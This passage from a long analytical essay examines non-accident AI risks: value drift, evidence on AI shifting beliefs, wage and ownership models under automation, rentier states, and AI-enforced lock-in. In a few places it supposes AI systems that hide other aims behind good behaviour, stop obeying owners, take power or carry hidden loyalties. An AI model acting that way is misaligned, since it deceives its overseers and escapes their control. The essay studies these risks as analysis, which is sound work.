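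However, people currently choose which AI systems survive. A reply to Hanson's post quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI with dogs. Blind competition might have made dogs selfish, but breeders wanted friendly ones and stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Companies likewise retrain chatbots that threaten users, because customers want helpful ones. Boudry's test for domestication is whether people control reproduction, and by that test house cats are only partly domestic.

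This suggests that AI is likely to keep fairly human values while people do the selecting, but that those values are much less secure if firms and governments start selecting for whatever wins. Value erosion is therefore more likely if people have already gradually lost influence. The comparison with dogs is also limited, because a breeder can see whether a dog bites, whereas a developer may see only good behaviour from a system that has other aims.

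AI would also change who the successors are. Earlier generations mostly gave way to their children by growing old and dying, but AI systems would arrive while billions of people were still alive and needed land, energy and food. Hanson says AIs are not yet rivals because they don't yet exist, but people living now can reasonably ask what will happen when they do. He also says the descendants most worth supporting include those that do the least harm to other descendants, and an AI economy that left no room for anyone's grandchildren would fail that test badly.

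With AI, there might also be no conscious being to enjoy the new values, a risk that changes from one set of human values to another have never carried. Human descendants will almost certainly be conscious. Hanson expects the same of advanced AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine would feel joy only if someone carefully designed it to, and neither side has good evidence.

These answers bear on accidents too. If Hanson is right that AIs with different values are worthy heirs, then a misaligned system that outlived humanity might not be a catastrophe, though the killing would still be terrible. Someone who dismisses fear of accidents for this reason can't easily point to value drift as a reason for concern about AI instead, because the same view makes drift look harmless. But people who dismiss that fear because they expect developers to solve alignment can still worry about drift.

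### What experiments show about beliefs

Researchers have started to measure whether AI changes what people think over hours or months, though no experiment can last 500 years. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), asked people whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Participants chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An algorithm that learned from their answers chose it about 65% of the time. Other people who then worked with the algorithm became more biased towards "sad" themselves.

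This is a small-scale feedback loop, in which the machine absorbed a slight human bias, amplified it and made people more biased in turn. People who worked with other people instead didn't show the same growth in bias. But an accurate algorithm improved people's judgements. Faces are a much simpler subject than morality, and the experiment doesn't show that people's values would shift in the same way.

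Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues looked for a larger feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), in which models learn beliefs from what people write, repeat them to users, and then learn from text that those users wrote under the models' influence. They simulated this process and also examined records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The range of ideas in the conversations narrowed suddenly after OpenAI released new versions, and stayed narrower.

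The drop fits their hypothesis, but it could have other causes. A new version may attract different users, or the same users may bring it more of their routine work. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix spreadsheets all day hasn't necessarily narrowed their beliefs. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and ask them about their views away from the chatbot.

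A better-controlled experiment looked at writing. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha recruited 118 people in India and the United States for *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). Some participants wrote with AI suggestions and others without. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. A change in style isn't necessarily a change in belief, but a person who keeps accepting someone else's description of a festival may come to see it that way.

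AI can change people's stated opinions when someone sets it up to do so. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with a range of models. Many moved towards the position the model argued for. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The study is better evidence about deliberate influence than about drift, since the researchers told the models which position to argue for.

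The 2026 study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to examining ordinary use, and it found that severe distortion of users' beliefs was rare in any one conversation. None of these experiments tests value erosion itself. To show that it occurs, researchers would have to find that AI spreads the values that help firms or states grow, at the expense of other values. A general narrowing of opinion would not be enough, because it could come from people learning the same truths or from a loop that amplifies the same mistakes.

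### How much value could drift destroy?

Even a peaceful and prosperous future might be far worse than it could have been. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value of the best feasible one. People in the past were often proud of societies that kept slaves or treated women as property. A rich and free future society could make a single comparable mistake, for instance by mistreating conscious machines, farming animals on a vast scale or using distant galaxies for something trivial.

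Their reasoning is clearest if a society's value is the product of its good features. Suppose there are five, such as how well it treats digital minds and what it does with the resources of space, and it gets each of them 80% right. Its value is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33% of the best possible. *F*, as used earlier, would be only about a third even without a catastrophe.

If the five things add up instead, the same society scores 80%, which illustrates the main objection. Many people think that once everyone is healthy, free and happy, the world is already close to as good as it could be. On this view, a trillion more happy lives in another galaxy would be nice, but their absence wouldn't make the future a failure. A society's values could then drift a good deal and still leave it close to the best possible future.

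MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that there may be no limit to how bad things can be, even if there is a limit to how good they can be, so a large enough injustice could still outweigh all the happiness. This is plausible for the mistreatment of billions of conscious machines, but much less persuasive for a missed opportunity that harms nobody. How much could be lost through drifting values therefore depends on whether empty galaxies count as a loss, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on every fact about AI.

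If the target is narrow, today's values have probably missed it too, and keeping them unchanged would be no safer than letting them change. People who changed their values after argument and experience might come closer to the target, as they did with slavery. But the Builders' values would come to dominate just because the Builders reinvested more, so it would be a coincidence if those values were also the best ones.

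## What happens to income and influence if labour is no longer needed

The Gardeners ended up far richer than they started, but the Builders owned the world. Most people could end up in the same position as the Gardeners if machines did all the work. Economists have modelled what would happen to wages in that case, but they have said much less about political influence, which may not rise and fall with wages.

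### When machines raise wages

A driver with a van can deliver more parcels than a courier on foot, so an employer can afford to pay the driver more. A van that drives itself replaces the driver, but it may still raise other people's wages, because customers who pay less for delivery have more to spend on things that only people can provide. Workers as a whole end up worse off only if too few of those things are left.

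In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, Krugman (2026) recalls that David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, dismissed fears for workers when he testified to Parliament in 1819 but shared them by 1821.

Economists measure how easily machines replace people with the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 5% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5, and if they use 20% more, it is about 2. As firms add machines, labour's share of income rises if the elasticity is below 1, because there are soon too few people to work with the extra machines and their value falls quickly. If it is above 1, the extra machines stay useful and their owners' share rises.

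In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour in the United States. They compare capital and labour to hammers and hands, since a hammer is of little use without a hand to swing it. They expect robots and AI to end capital's dependence on labour, because a robot would not need a worker to operate it.

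### Wages can fall before machines can do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how that could happen. It divides all work into tiny tasks, such as adding up numbers or reading the expression on a student's face, and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do harder tasks each year. The economy needs every kind of task, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

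Suppose the economy needs similar amounts of 100 kinds of task. People can do 100 units of work a day and machines can do 300. If machines can do 60 of the kinds, they supply 5 units of each, while people supply 2.5 units of each of the other 40. Human work is the bottleneck, so wages are high.

Now suppose machines learn to do 90 of the kinds of task. They could supply about 3.3 units of each, and people could supply 10 units of each of the remaining ten, far more than anyone needs. Many people therefore have to go back to tasks that machines also do, where a person can earn only as much as a machine that does the same amount of work. Competition then lowers everyone's wages to that level, even though machines still can't do ten kinds of task.

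With these numbers, the turning point comes when machines can do 75 of the 100 kinds of work, because they supply 300 of the 400 units. Building more machines delays it. If machines could do 3,000 units of work, they would supply 33 units of each of their 90 tasks, and people would be the bottleneck again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which eventually lowers wages, and the building of machines, which raises them. They simulate four versions of this race.

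| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse sooner |
| Early wave | Many tasks soon, with a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then recover |

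*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a less technical account of the same model, explains that wages in the baseline AGI scenario collapse before full automation. In the early-wave scenario, wages recover because machines eventually become plentiful enough to make the remaining human work scarce again.

One objection is that people will find new jobs, as they did when machines took over most farm work. The technology writer Ben Thompson makes this argument, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs combine old abilities. Someone who writes prompts for an AI has to decide what they want, write it down, read the answer and judge whether to try again, and people did all of this before AI existed. A machine that could do every basic mental task could also do any new job that combines them.

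In Korinek and Suh's basic model, all workers are interchangeable. In a version where workers have different skills, a shrinking group of "superstars" earns more and more, while most people's work loses its value. Scarce natural resources could worsen this loss by slowing the building of machines. Wages could keep rising if a society reserved enough jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for humans. A society could also slow automation down, which would raise wages but mean giving up a growing share of the output it could have had.

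### The cost of computing as a limit on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies where such an economy ends up in the long run. He assumes that people discover how to do every kind of work, including physical work done through robots, with a finite amount of computing. He also assumes that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit.

He then separates *bottleneck* work, which growth can't continue without, from *supplementary* work, which people value but could manage with a fixed amount of. Energy production is probably bottleneck work and live theatre supplementary. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but they may never take over some of the supplementary work because the computing power would be more useful elsewhere.

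The cost of computing then limits wages. Suppose it would take $30,000 worth of computing to do an accountant's work for a year. No firm will pay an accountant more than that. But if AI is also doing some of the accounting, a firm will pay an accountant about $30,000, because hiring one frees that much computing for something else. Actors might earn less than it would cost to replace them with AI, which would explain why they hadn't been replaced.

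In the case where all work is a bottleneck, his result is

output = *A* × (*Q* + *R*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing, *R* is the computing it would take to replace all its workers, and *A* is what a unit of computing produces. Workers earn *A* × *R* in total, so labour's share is *R* ÷ (*Q* + *R*). As *Q* grows, this share approaches zero while wages level off. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion people would then do about one part in 10²⁶ of the work.

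Restrepo also proves that total wages would never be lower than before AGI. If they were, some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. This doesn't rule out Korinek and Suh's collapse, because Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing at all. Wages could climb well above that level and then drop. In his own model, when a new program learns the last task that only a profession's members could do, their wages fall suddenly if computing is plentiful and change gradually if it is scarce.

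His guarantee covers workers as a group, so some of them could still lose. It also depends on computing and human skill being the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would have to bid against data centres for land and energy. Restrepo replies that AI should help to expand the supply of both, and that wages and rents combined would rise even if it didn't. But a worker who rents could still be worse off, because the increase could come from higher rents rather than higher wages.

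The limit on wages applies only if employers are free to switch to machines. A law requiring judges to be human would remove that limit for judges and would also keep people in a position of power. But people would need enough influence to keep the law in force.

### Does influence follow pay or share?

Suppose output rises from 100 to 10,000 while total wages rise from 60 to 120. Workers earn twice as much, but their share of income falls from 60% to 1.2%. The income of capital owners rises from 40, two-thirds of what workers earned, to 9,880, about 82 times what workers now earn.

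Some kinds of influence depend on absolute income. Someone whose income has doubled can more easily afford to take a day off for a protest or send a child to law school. But when people compete for the same thing, relative income matters more. If workers and owners each spend 1% of their income on opposite sides of a referendum, workers used to outspend owners by 0.6 to 0.4, but now they spend 1.2 and the owners spend 98.8. The owners might still lose, since voters can watch only so many advertisements, but they could also hire nearly every good lobbyist in the country.

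Labour's share of income is a poor guide to how much workers can gain by striking. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny share of national income, but they can ground every airliner in the country. In the original economy, a general strike would have reduced output by far more than the 60 that workers earned, because most machines would have stood idle. In an economy that follows Restrepo's formula, machines don't need people, so a general strike would reduce output by only the 1.2% that workers produce. Restrepo's title refers to the contrast between today's economy, which would collapse if half of all workers stopped working, and his model, in which hardly anyone would notice.

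The right to vote doesn't depend on a person's wages or share of total income. Retired people do no paid work, yet elected governments are usually reluctant to cut their pensions, because so many of them vote. As long as elections decide who governs, a majority that earns 1.2% of income can vote to tax the other 98.8%. The economic argument for a general loss of influence therefore also depends on the claim that democracy can't survive for long once most people can no longer bargain by refusing to work.

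### What resource-rich states suggest

Rentier states that depend on oil or mineral revenue offer some evidence about this claim. Drago and Laine (2025) base their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on a comparison with these states. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments that depend on AI revenue to lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, and they expect the same of companies.

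Drago and Laine fear that today's power structures would then become permanent. They are concerned about inequality, but *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, is mainly about society having less reason to care about people and ordinary people losing the chance to change society.

Studies of resource states give the comparison some support. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, and some were autocracies before anyone found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make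 them less democratic.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appeared only around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the money from oil, and then governments took control of it. If that is right, it matters a great deal who receives the income from AI. A government that taxes private AI companies might be less independent of its citizens than one that owns the data centres, although it would also have to keep the companies happy.

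Botswana, like Norway, is a good counterexample. Diamonds provide a large part of Botswana's government revenue and employ few of its people, yet it has held regular elections since independence in 1966, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed throughout. Venezuela is a warning in the other direction, since it had been an oil-dependent democracy for four decades before Chávez took office. Still, most of the evidence concerns autocracies that stayed autocratic, so it gives less reason to expect an established democracy to fail.

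In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do the great majority of the work. The economy would stop without them, but they can't vote and have very little say in how the country is run. So being needed isn't enough to give workers influence if a government can prevent them from organising and easily replace anyone who complains. The citizens, whose labour matters much less, receive free health care and well-paid government jobs, but have little control over their rulers.

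Oil states are therefore better evidence that a government might keep its citizens comfortable without listening to them than that it would abandon them. This matches the worked example, in which pay rises but bargaining power disappears. However, the Gulf's rulers support fairly few citizens, and they want those citizens' loyalty. It is less clear how they would treat people whose loyalty had no value to them.

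### Who owns the machines

If everyone owned an equal part of the machines, the fall in labour's share would matter much less. Trammell and Patel argue that ownership will instead become extremely concentrated. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless something like a war or heavy taxation interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when building up capital also raised wages, but will probably be right about an automated future.

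They start with how unequal ownership already is. The *Gini coefficient* is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall. Property, usually a home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer 50%, and a cheap house isn't useful for building robots. If all income came from capital, incomes would be at least as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75 or more. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

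If labour is no longer needed, inequality could keep growing, because the rich tend to save more and can also get better returns, partly by investing in private companies that small savers can't. Poor countries would suffer too. They have been catching up by importing machines for workers who lacked them, and that would no longer help if machines didn't need workers.

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. People save less for their heirs than for themselves, so taxing inheritances would reduce saving by less than taxing the wealth people keep for their own use. They also suggest helping small investors pool their money and requiring the rich to spend a minimum amount each year.

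A tax on capital would be hard to enforce because owners of capital can build their next factory in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital grows by 5% a year and the investor puts all the growth into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. If capital grows by 100% a year, this takes less than a year. A country that attracted enough capital this way might also become too powerful for others to punish.

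Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labour's share could fall a long way without approaching zero. For it to approach zero, investors would have to keep adding machines for ever, and they will do that only while new machines are profitable. Suppose an investor wants a return of 5% a year and expects a $100,000 robot to lose half its value within a year because a better model will be out. The robot has to earn $55,000 that year to be worth buying. Fast progress in AI makes machines obsolete sooner, so investment could level off while labour still received 30% or 40% of income.

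This is a good objection, and it also applies to Restrepo, who assumes that computing grows without limit. If Albrecht is right about the long-run outcome, employers would still need people and a strike would still hurt them. He is less convincing when he says that labour would be *worthless* if machines could replace it perfectly, because workers in Restrepo's model compete with perfect replacements and still earn the value of the computing they save.

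Albrecht also thinks a tax on capital would hurt workers on the way to full automation, because there would be fewer machines to make their work valuable. Korinek and Suh's model supports this, since building more machines keeps wages up during the race. Once machines can do everything, wages in their model no longer depend on how many machines there are, so the tax would harm workers much less. But by then workers would have lost most of their power to demand it. A government could pass the tax early and have it start only when labour's share of income fell below some level, although a later government could repeal it.

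Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the income from it. Alaska has done something similar on a small scale since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. But in 2016 its governor cut the payment by about half to save money. A similar decision would halve the income of people who lived entirely on such a payment.

For this reason Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership of the capital itself, so that power as well as income is widely shared. Ownership would be harder to take away than a payment, but it might not give people much power. Someone who owns one ten-millionth of a company can vote at its meetings without noticeably affecting what the company does.

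Trammell and Patel think democracy can outlast the need for labour, and that while democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier, because governments will no longer have to reward people for working hard. Drago and Laine want to develop technology that keeps people economically relevant, but Trammell and Patel think trying to keep labour a bottleneck permanently would be hopeless. They compare the problem to exercise. When the physical work that kept people fit disappeared, the solution was to go to the gym.

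But their suggestion for the political equivalent of a gym is alarming. They note that people can have power because they can destroy things, as well as because they are needed, and that AI may spread the ability to destroy. They hope this could give people enough power to demand a say without letting them cause a global catastrophe. But a government whose citizens could all make dangerous viruses would have a good excuse to watch them constantly, so people might well end up with less influence.

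Thompson also doubts that AI could do everything while today's property laws stayed in place. He has a point, because owners who rely on AI to run and guard their property keep it only if the AI continues to obey them. If it stops obeying, it will hardly matter how evenly ownership of the data centres was shared.

### Jobs and labour's share in 2026

Nobody can yet observe a fully automated economy, and in Korinek and Suh's model wages can look healthy until shortly before they collapse. Good employment figures are therefore only weak evidence about what comes later. Bad figures are weak evidence too, because AI could take over many entry-level tasks and then be slower to take over harder ones.

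In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) give some of the most detailed evidence on jobs. They used payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026, and sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the less exposed occupations, it had grown by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, this gap had been 15%.

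Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Total employment in their sample rose about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%.

They don't claim that AI caused the gap, which shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT. They cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use AI, but these count even someone who uses it to tidy up an email. Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't may not isolate its effect either, because firms that were already growing may be more likely to adopt it.

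The amount of human work needed to build more machines would be more direct evidence about full automation. In Forethought's podcast interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Philip Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. If firms needed less and less human labour to build robots and data centres at every stage, including mining and repairs, labour would be ceasing to be a bottleneck even if most people still had jobs.

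Labour's share of income is already falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.0% of output for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives a lower figure because it compares pay with the income of the whole economy. Both are well below the 60% or so that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for more than a century. Small changes mean little because the bureau revises its figures. In September, for example, it had put the second quarter at 52.8%, also a record low at the time.

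Real hourly pay nevertheless rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This is a very mild version of the worked example, with pay rising while labour's share is at a record low. Firms still need nearly all of these workers, so a strike could hurt them despite the low share.

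AI can't explain most of the fall in labour's share either. Scheid (2026) reports that the share averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020, so much of the decline came before firms had capable AI. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the decline partly to weaker trade unions and to companies moving factory jobs abroad. To the extent that weaker unions caused it, workers lost influence first, and that loss reduced their share of income.

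## Whether anything short of extinction can shape the far future

American trade unions shrank through the 1920s and grew rapidly in the 1930s, so workers who have lost influence since the 1980s might regain it. Fifty years without influence would matter a great deal to those workers. But *longtermists* think an action's most important effects are usually those on the far future, so the loss would matter much less to them unless it still made a difference in a million years.

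Few political changes last anywhere near that long. Suppose campaigners win a law that gives every citizen a share in AI companies, and the law has a 10% chance of being repealed each decade. The chance that it lasts a thousand years is about 1 in 38,000. Even if it did last, other campaigners might have won the same law a century later, in which case the first campaign would have made little difference after that century. The washing-out argument is that the effects of nearly everything people do fade in this way, within years or centuries.

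Extinction seems to be an exception, because it lasts without anyone maintaining it and no later government can reverse it. Someone trying to prevent it need only think that a future with people in it is better, on balance, than an empty one. They don't have to predict what people will do with that future. Many longtermists have therefore concentrated on preventing extinction and left the quality of the future to the people who will live in it.

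Acting early in a great change doesn't necessarily give someone influence over its long-term effects. The steam engine transformed the world, but Garfinkel doubts that an Englishman who foresaw industrialisation in 1780 could have done much to improve its effects on the world today. If he had kept steam engines out of England, another country would probably have built them. If he had campaigned for safer mills, he might have saved many lives without changing anything about the twenty-first century. He also would have had no way of knowing that he should worry about carbon dioxide.

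### Religions, constitutions and wars

William MacAskill replies to the washing-out argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He accepts that an event escapes the argument only if it could easily have gone the other way, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and those effects change how good someone should expect the future to be.

The major religions, Garfinkel's main examples of lock-in, have lasted for thousands of years. But the effects of Christianity were not foreseeable. A merchant in Corinth who gave money to St Paul could not have known whether he was improving the twenty-first century. Some later Christians ran slave ships, and others led the campaign to stop them.

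The men who wrote the American constitution in 1787 may have done better than Garfinkel's Englishman. MacAskill points out that some of their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over two centuries. He thinks they could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds them into institutions that AI enforces. However, the constitution also protected slavery until after a civil war. It may owe its long life partly to luck, since France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791. The people who designed the AI-enforced institutions would also have far more control over the result than anyone had in 1787.

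Rulers have often tried to make their beliefs permanent by force. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, according to Forethought, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Yet two centuries later, southern France was a Protestant stronghold. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, but she died after five years on the throne, and Elizabeth I then outlawed the Mass.

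The Second World War is a better example of foresight. People who fought Hitler could correctly say in advance which outcome would be better. But nobody knows how long a Nazi empire would have lasted, and even the Soviet Union, one of the victors, collapsed within fifty years.

None of these cases clearly meets all three conditions, which is what a sceptic would expect. MacAskill doesn't think this settles the matter. He compares history to a ball on a roulette wheel, which moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot and stays there. The comparison shows only that a long period of change can end, so he also needs a reason to think that this one will. His reason is that AI might remove several of the causes of past change. For example, Mary I's policy ended because she died and couldn't choose her successor's beliefs.

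### How a regime could outlast its founders

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case for lock-in, which MacAskill summarises and extends. Until now, a world government that wanted its constitution to remain in force for ever could only have written the text down and hoped that later judges would read it the same way.

With advanced AI, the government could train a system to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It could store copies in many places so that no fire or war would destroy them all. Later versions would learn and might drift from that goal, so the government could regularly restart the original and have it check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

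Exact copying would keep a constitution's meaning from slowly changing. It would also preserve every mistake its drafters made and leave the system without guidance in situations they never imagined. Madison's views, for example, might be little help in deciding whether a person who makes a thousand digital copies of herself gets a thousand votes. The method also depends on solving alignment. If the government trains the system badly, copying may preserve a goal that nobody chose.

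Death has been another major source of change. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind onto computers in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. There would be no struggle to succeed him, but the copies might not trust one another, since each would know how Stalin treated his colleagues. An AI whose only goal was to enforce a constitution would avoid this problem, because its goal would be the same whichever copy was in charge. Medicine might also keep human rulers alive indefinitely, although their values could still change.

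Automated enforcement would end the regime's dependence on officials and soldiers, who have often refused orders. Every police robot could have the goal of enforcing the constitution, and one of its jobs would be to stop anyone from building robots with a different goal. The dictatorship might not need to watch its citizens closely, because they could all sincerely support it. If most new minds were AIs, their designers could make them support the regime, and with enough technology parents could choose their children's preferences too.

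A democracy could use the same technology to make its own prejudices permanent. If moral progress happens partly because children grow up to disagree with their parents, parents who choose their children's moral views could end it without meaning any harm. Adults might also alter their own minds. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, perhaps under pressure from other believers to prove their loyalty.

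However, if every police robot is a copy of the same system, they all share its flaws, and an enemy who found a flaw could disable the whole force at once. Human soldiers are less reliable, but they seldom all fail in the same way.

The next danger to a regime comes from outside. A world government has no foreign rivals, and two countries could get a similar result with a treaty that their armies' AI systems enforced. A balance of power could also last if attacking is much harder than defending, which MacAskill thinks could be true of star systems. The groups that were strongest or richest when people first settled space could then keep the star systems they claimed for as long as they liked, whether governments auctioned them or let whoever arrived first keep them. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond would take only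 minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. Even so, the regime could split into factions, or its settlers could meet aliens.

Finally, new inventions upset old regimes, as do plagues, famines and bad decisions. Advanced AI might predict most disasters, and eventually there may be nothing important left to invent. But in the decades before that, technology would be changing faster than ever, and past inventions have repeatedly shifted power from one group to another. A regime that seized control early in this period would be trying to make itself permanent when new inventions were most likely to upset it.

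### Can a short reign become a permanent one?

MacAskill answers that rulers needn't make their rule permanent all at once. A world government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls from one stage to the next. After ten such stages, the government would have lasted 10,230 years. If it had a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, it would have only a 35% chance of getting that far, and it would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk started at 10% but halved with every stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. So each stage must be safer than the one before, even though it is longer and leaves more time for something to go wrong.

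Nobody has good evidence about which of these patterns a real regime would follow. Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case that this may be the most important century in history. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". In 2018 Garfinkel thought it unlikely that anyone would soon make a truly irreversible decision about AI, even if progress was rapid.

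It is easier to believe that rulers would try. Rulers have long tried to entrench themselves, and one who expected to live forever would have a selfish reason to make their rule permanent, as well as an ideological one. Well-meaning people could be tempted too. For example, a democrat who could permanently prevent fascism might think it reckless not to.

MacAskill measures the stakes by the variance in the value of the future, which is large if very good and very bad futures are both realistic possibilities. He expects events this century to reduce it by about a third, mostly through something other than human extinction or AI takeover. That figure is his judgement and isn't derived from a model. It is compatible with considerable doubt about lock-in, since two-thirds of the variance would remain.

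Foresight is a separate problem. Garfinkel doubts that anyone can judge what would be good to lock in. That is a serious difficulty for people who want to write a permanent constitution, because the rest of the world will change so much around it. It is much less serious for people who want to stop a dictator from becoming permanent, because they don't need a complete theory of the good to want to avoid that. MacAskill notes that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and one of them might torture enemies for entertainment. A dictator might also never have to listen to anyone who disagreed.

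The case that people today can shape the far future is therefore stronger for preventing the worst kinds of lock-in than for choosing the best kind. Keeping several groups in power would also keep more options open, but it could increase the risk of war between them.

### Would a war between great powers matter for ever?

AI could make a great-power war more likely. Garfinkel noted that many scholars of international security think conflict is especially likely when some countries are gaining power over others, and AI might cause such shifts. It might also make attacking easier than defending, or lead to accidental escalation. Leaders are more likely to misjudge their enemies when neither side has used the new weapons before. Unemployment and inequality caused by AI could also damage institutions at home. But Garfinkel stressed that hardly anyone had studied these risks, and that AI might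 not be destabilising at all.

The effects of even a terrible war can fade. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people alive when it began, and bombing destroyed much of urban Germany and Japan. Thirty years later, West Germany and Japan were among the richest countries in the world. A war would shape the far future only if it did damage that later generations couldn't repair.

Most obviously, it could kill everyone, or so many people that the survivors never rebuild. Nuclear weapons together with engineered diseases might do this, though killing everyone would be hard because people live in so many different places.

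A much smaller war could have permanent effects if it happened just as AI-enforced institutions were becoming possible. Suppose two countries fight such a war and 2% of the world's population dies. If it ends in a truce, the world may recover as it did after 1945. If one side wins outright and installs its own AI police everywhere, the war may have decided who governs for the rest of history. In that case, the number of deaths would be a poor guide to the war's long-run importance.

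A war could also make an accident more likely. A country that is losing might give an untested AI system control of its weapons, even if its engineers warn that they don't understand the system's goals. If the system then took power, it would be reasonable to blame both the war and the system.

The prospect of lock-in could cause a war. Countries that lose an ordinary contest can hope to recover, as Germany and Japan did after the Second World War, but a government that expects its rival to control it forever has more reason to attack while it still can. If both sides expect a small lead in AI to become decisive, the side slightly behind may be more likely to start a war.

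The treaties described earlier could remove that motive, but each country would need to check that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this will be possible in principle, once researchers can read a system's goals from its internal structure. Until then, the countries would have to rely on trust and on inspections that might miss a hidden loyalty.

It is also hard to predict whether a great-power war would make the far future better or worse. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war that destroyed them would kill many people and set AI back by years. That might give researchers time to solve alignment, or it might leave the next stage of AI development to frightened governments working in secret. Great-power war is therefore a borderline case. It could plainly have permanent effects, but its immediate harms are much easier to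 foresee than its effects in a million years. People who work to prevent such a war can be confident that they are doing good, but they can be less sure that the benefits will last.

### Is extinction itself permanent?

Even preventing extinction can have little effect on the far future. If people stop a pandemic that would have killed everyone this decade, but humanity dies out fifty years later anyway, they have added only fifty years. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% a century, the chance of surviving another 100,000 years would be about 1 in 23,000. So preventing extinction now has an enormous effect on the far future only if the risk later falls close to zero. The same is true of attempts to improve the future, since even the best constitution has no effect after humanity dies out.

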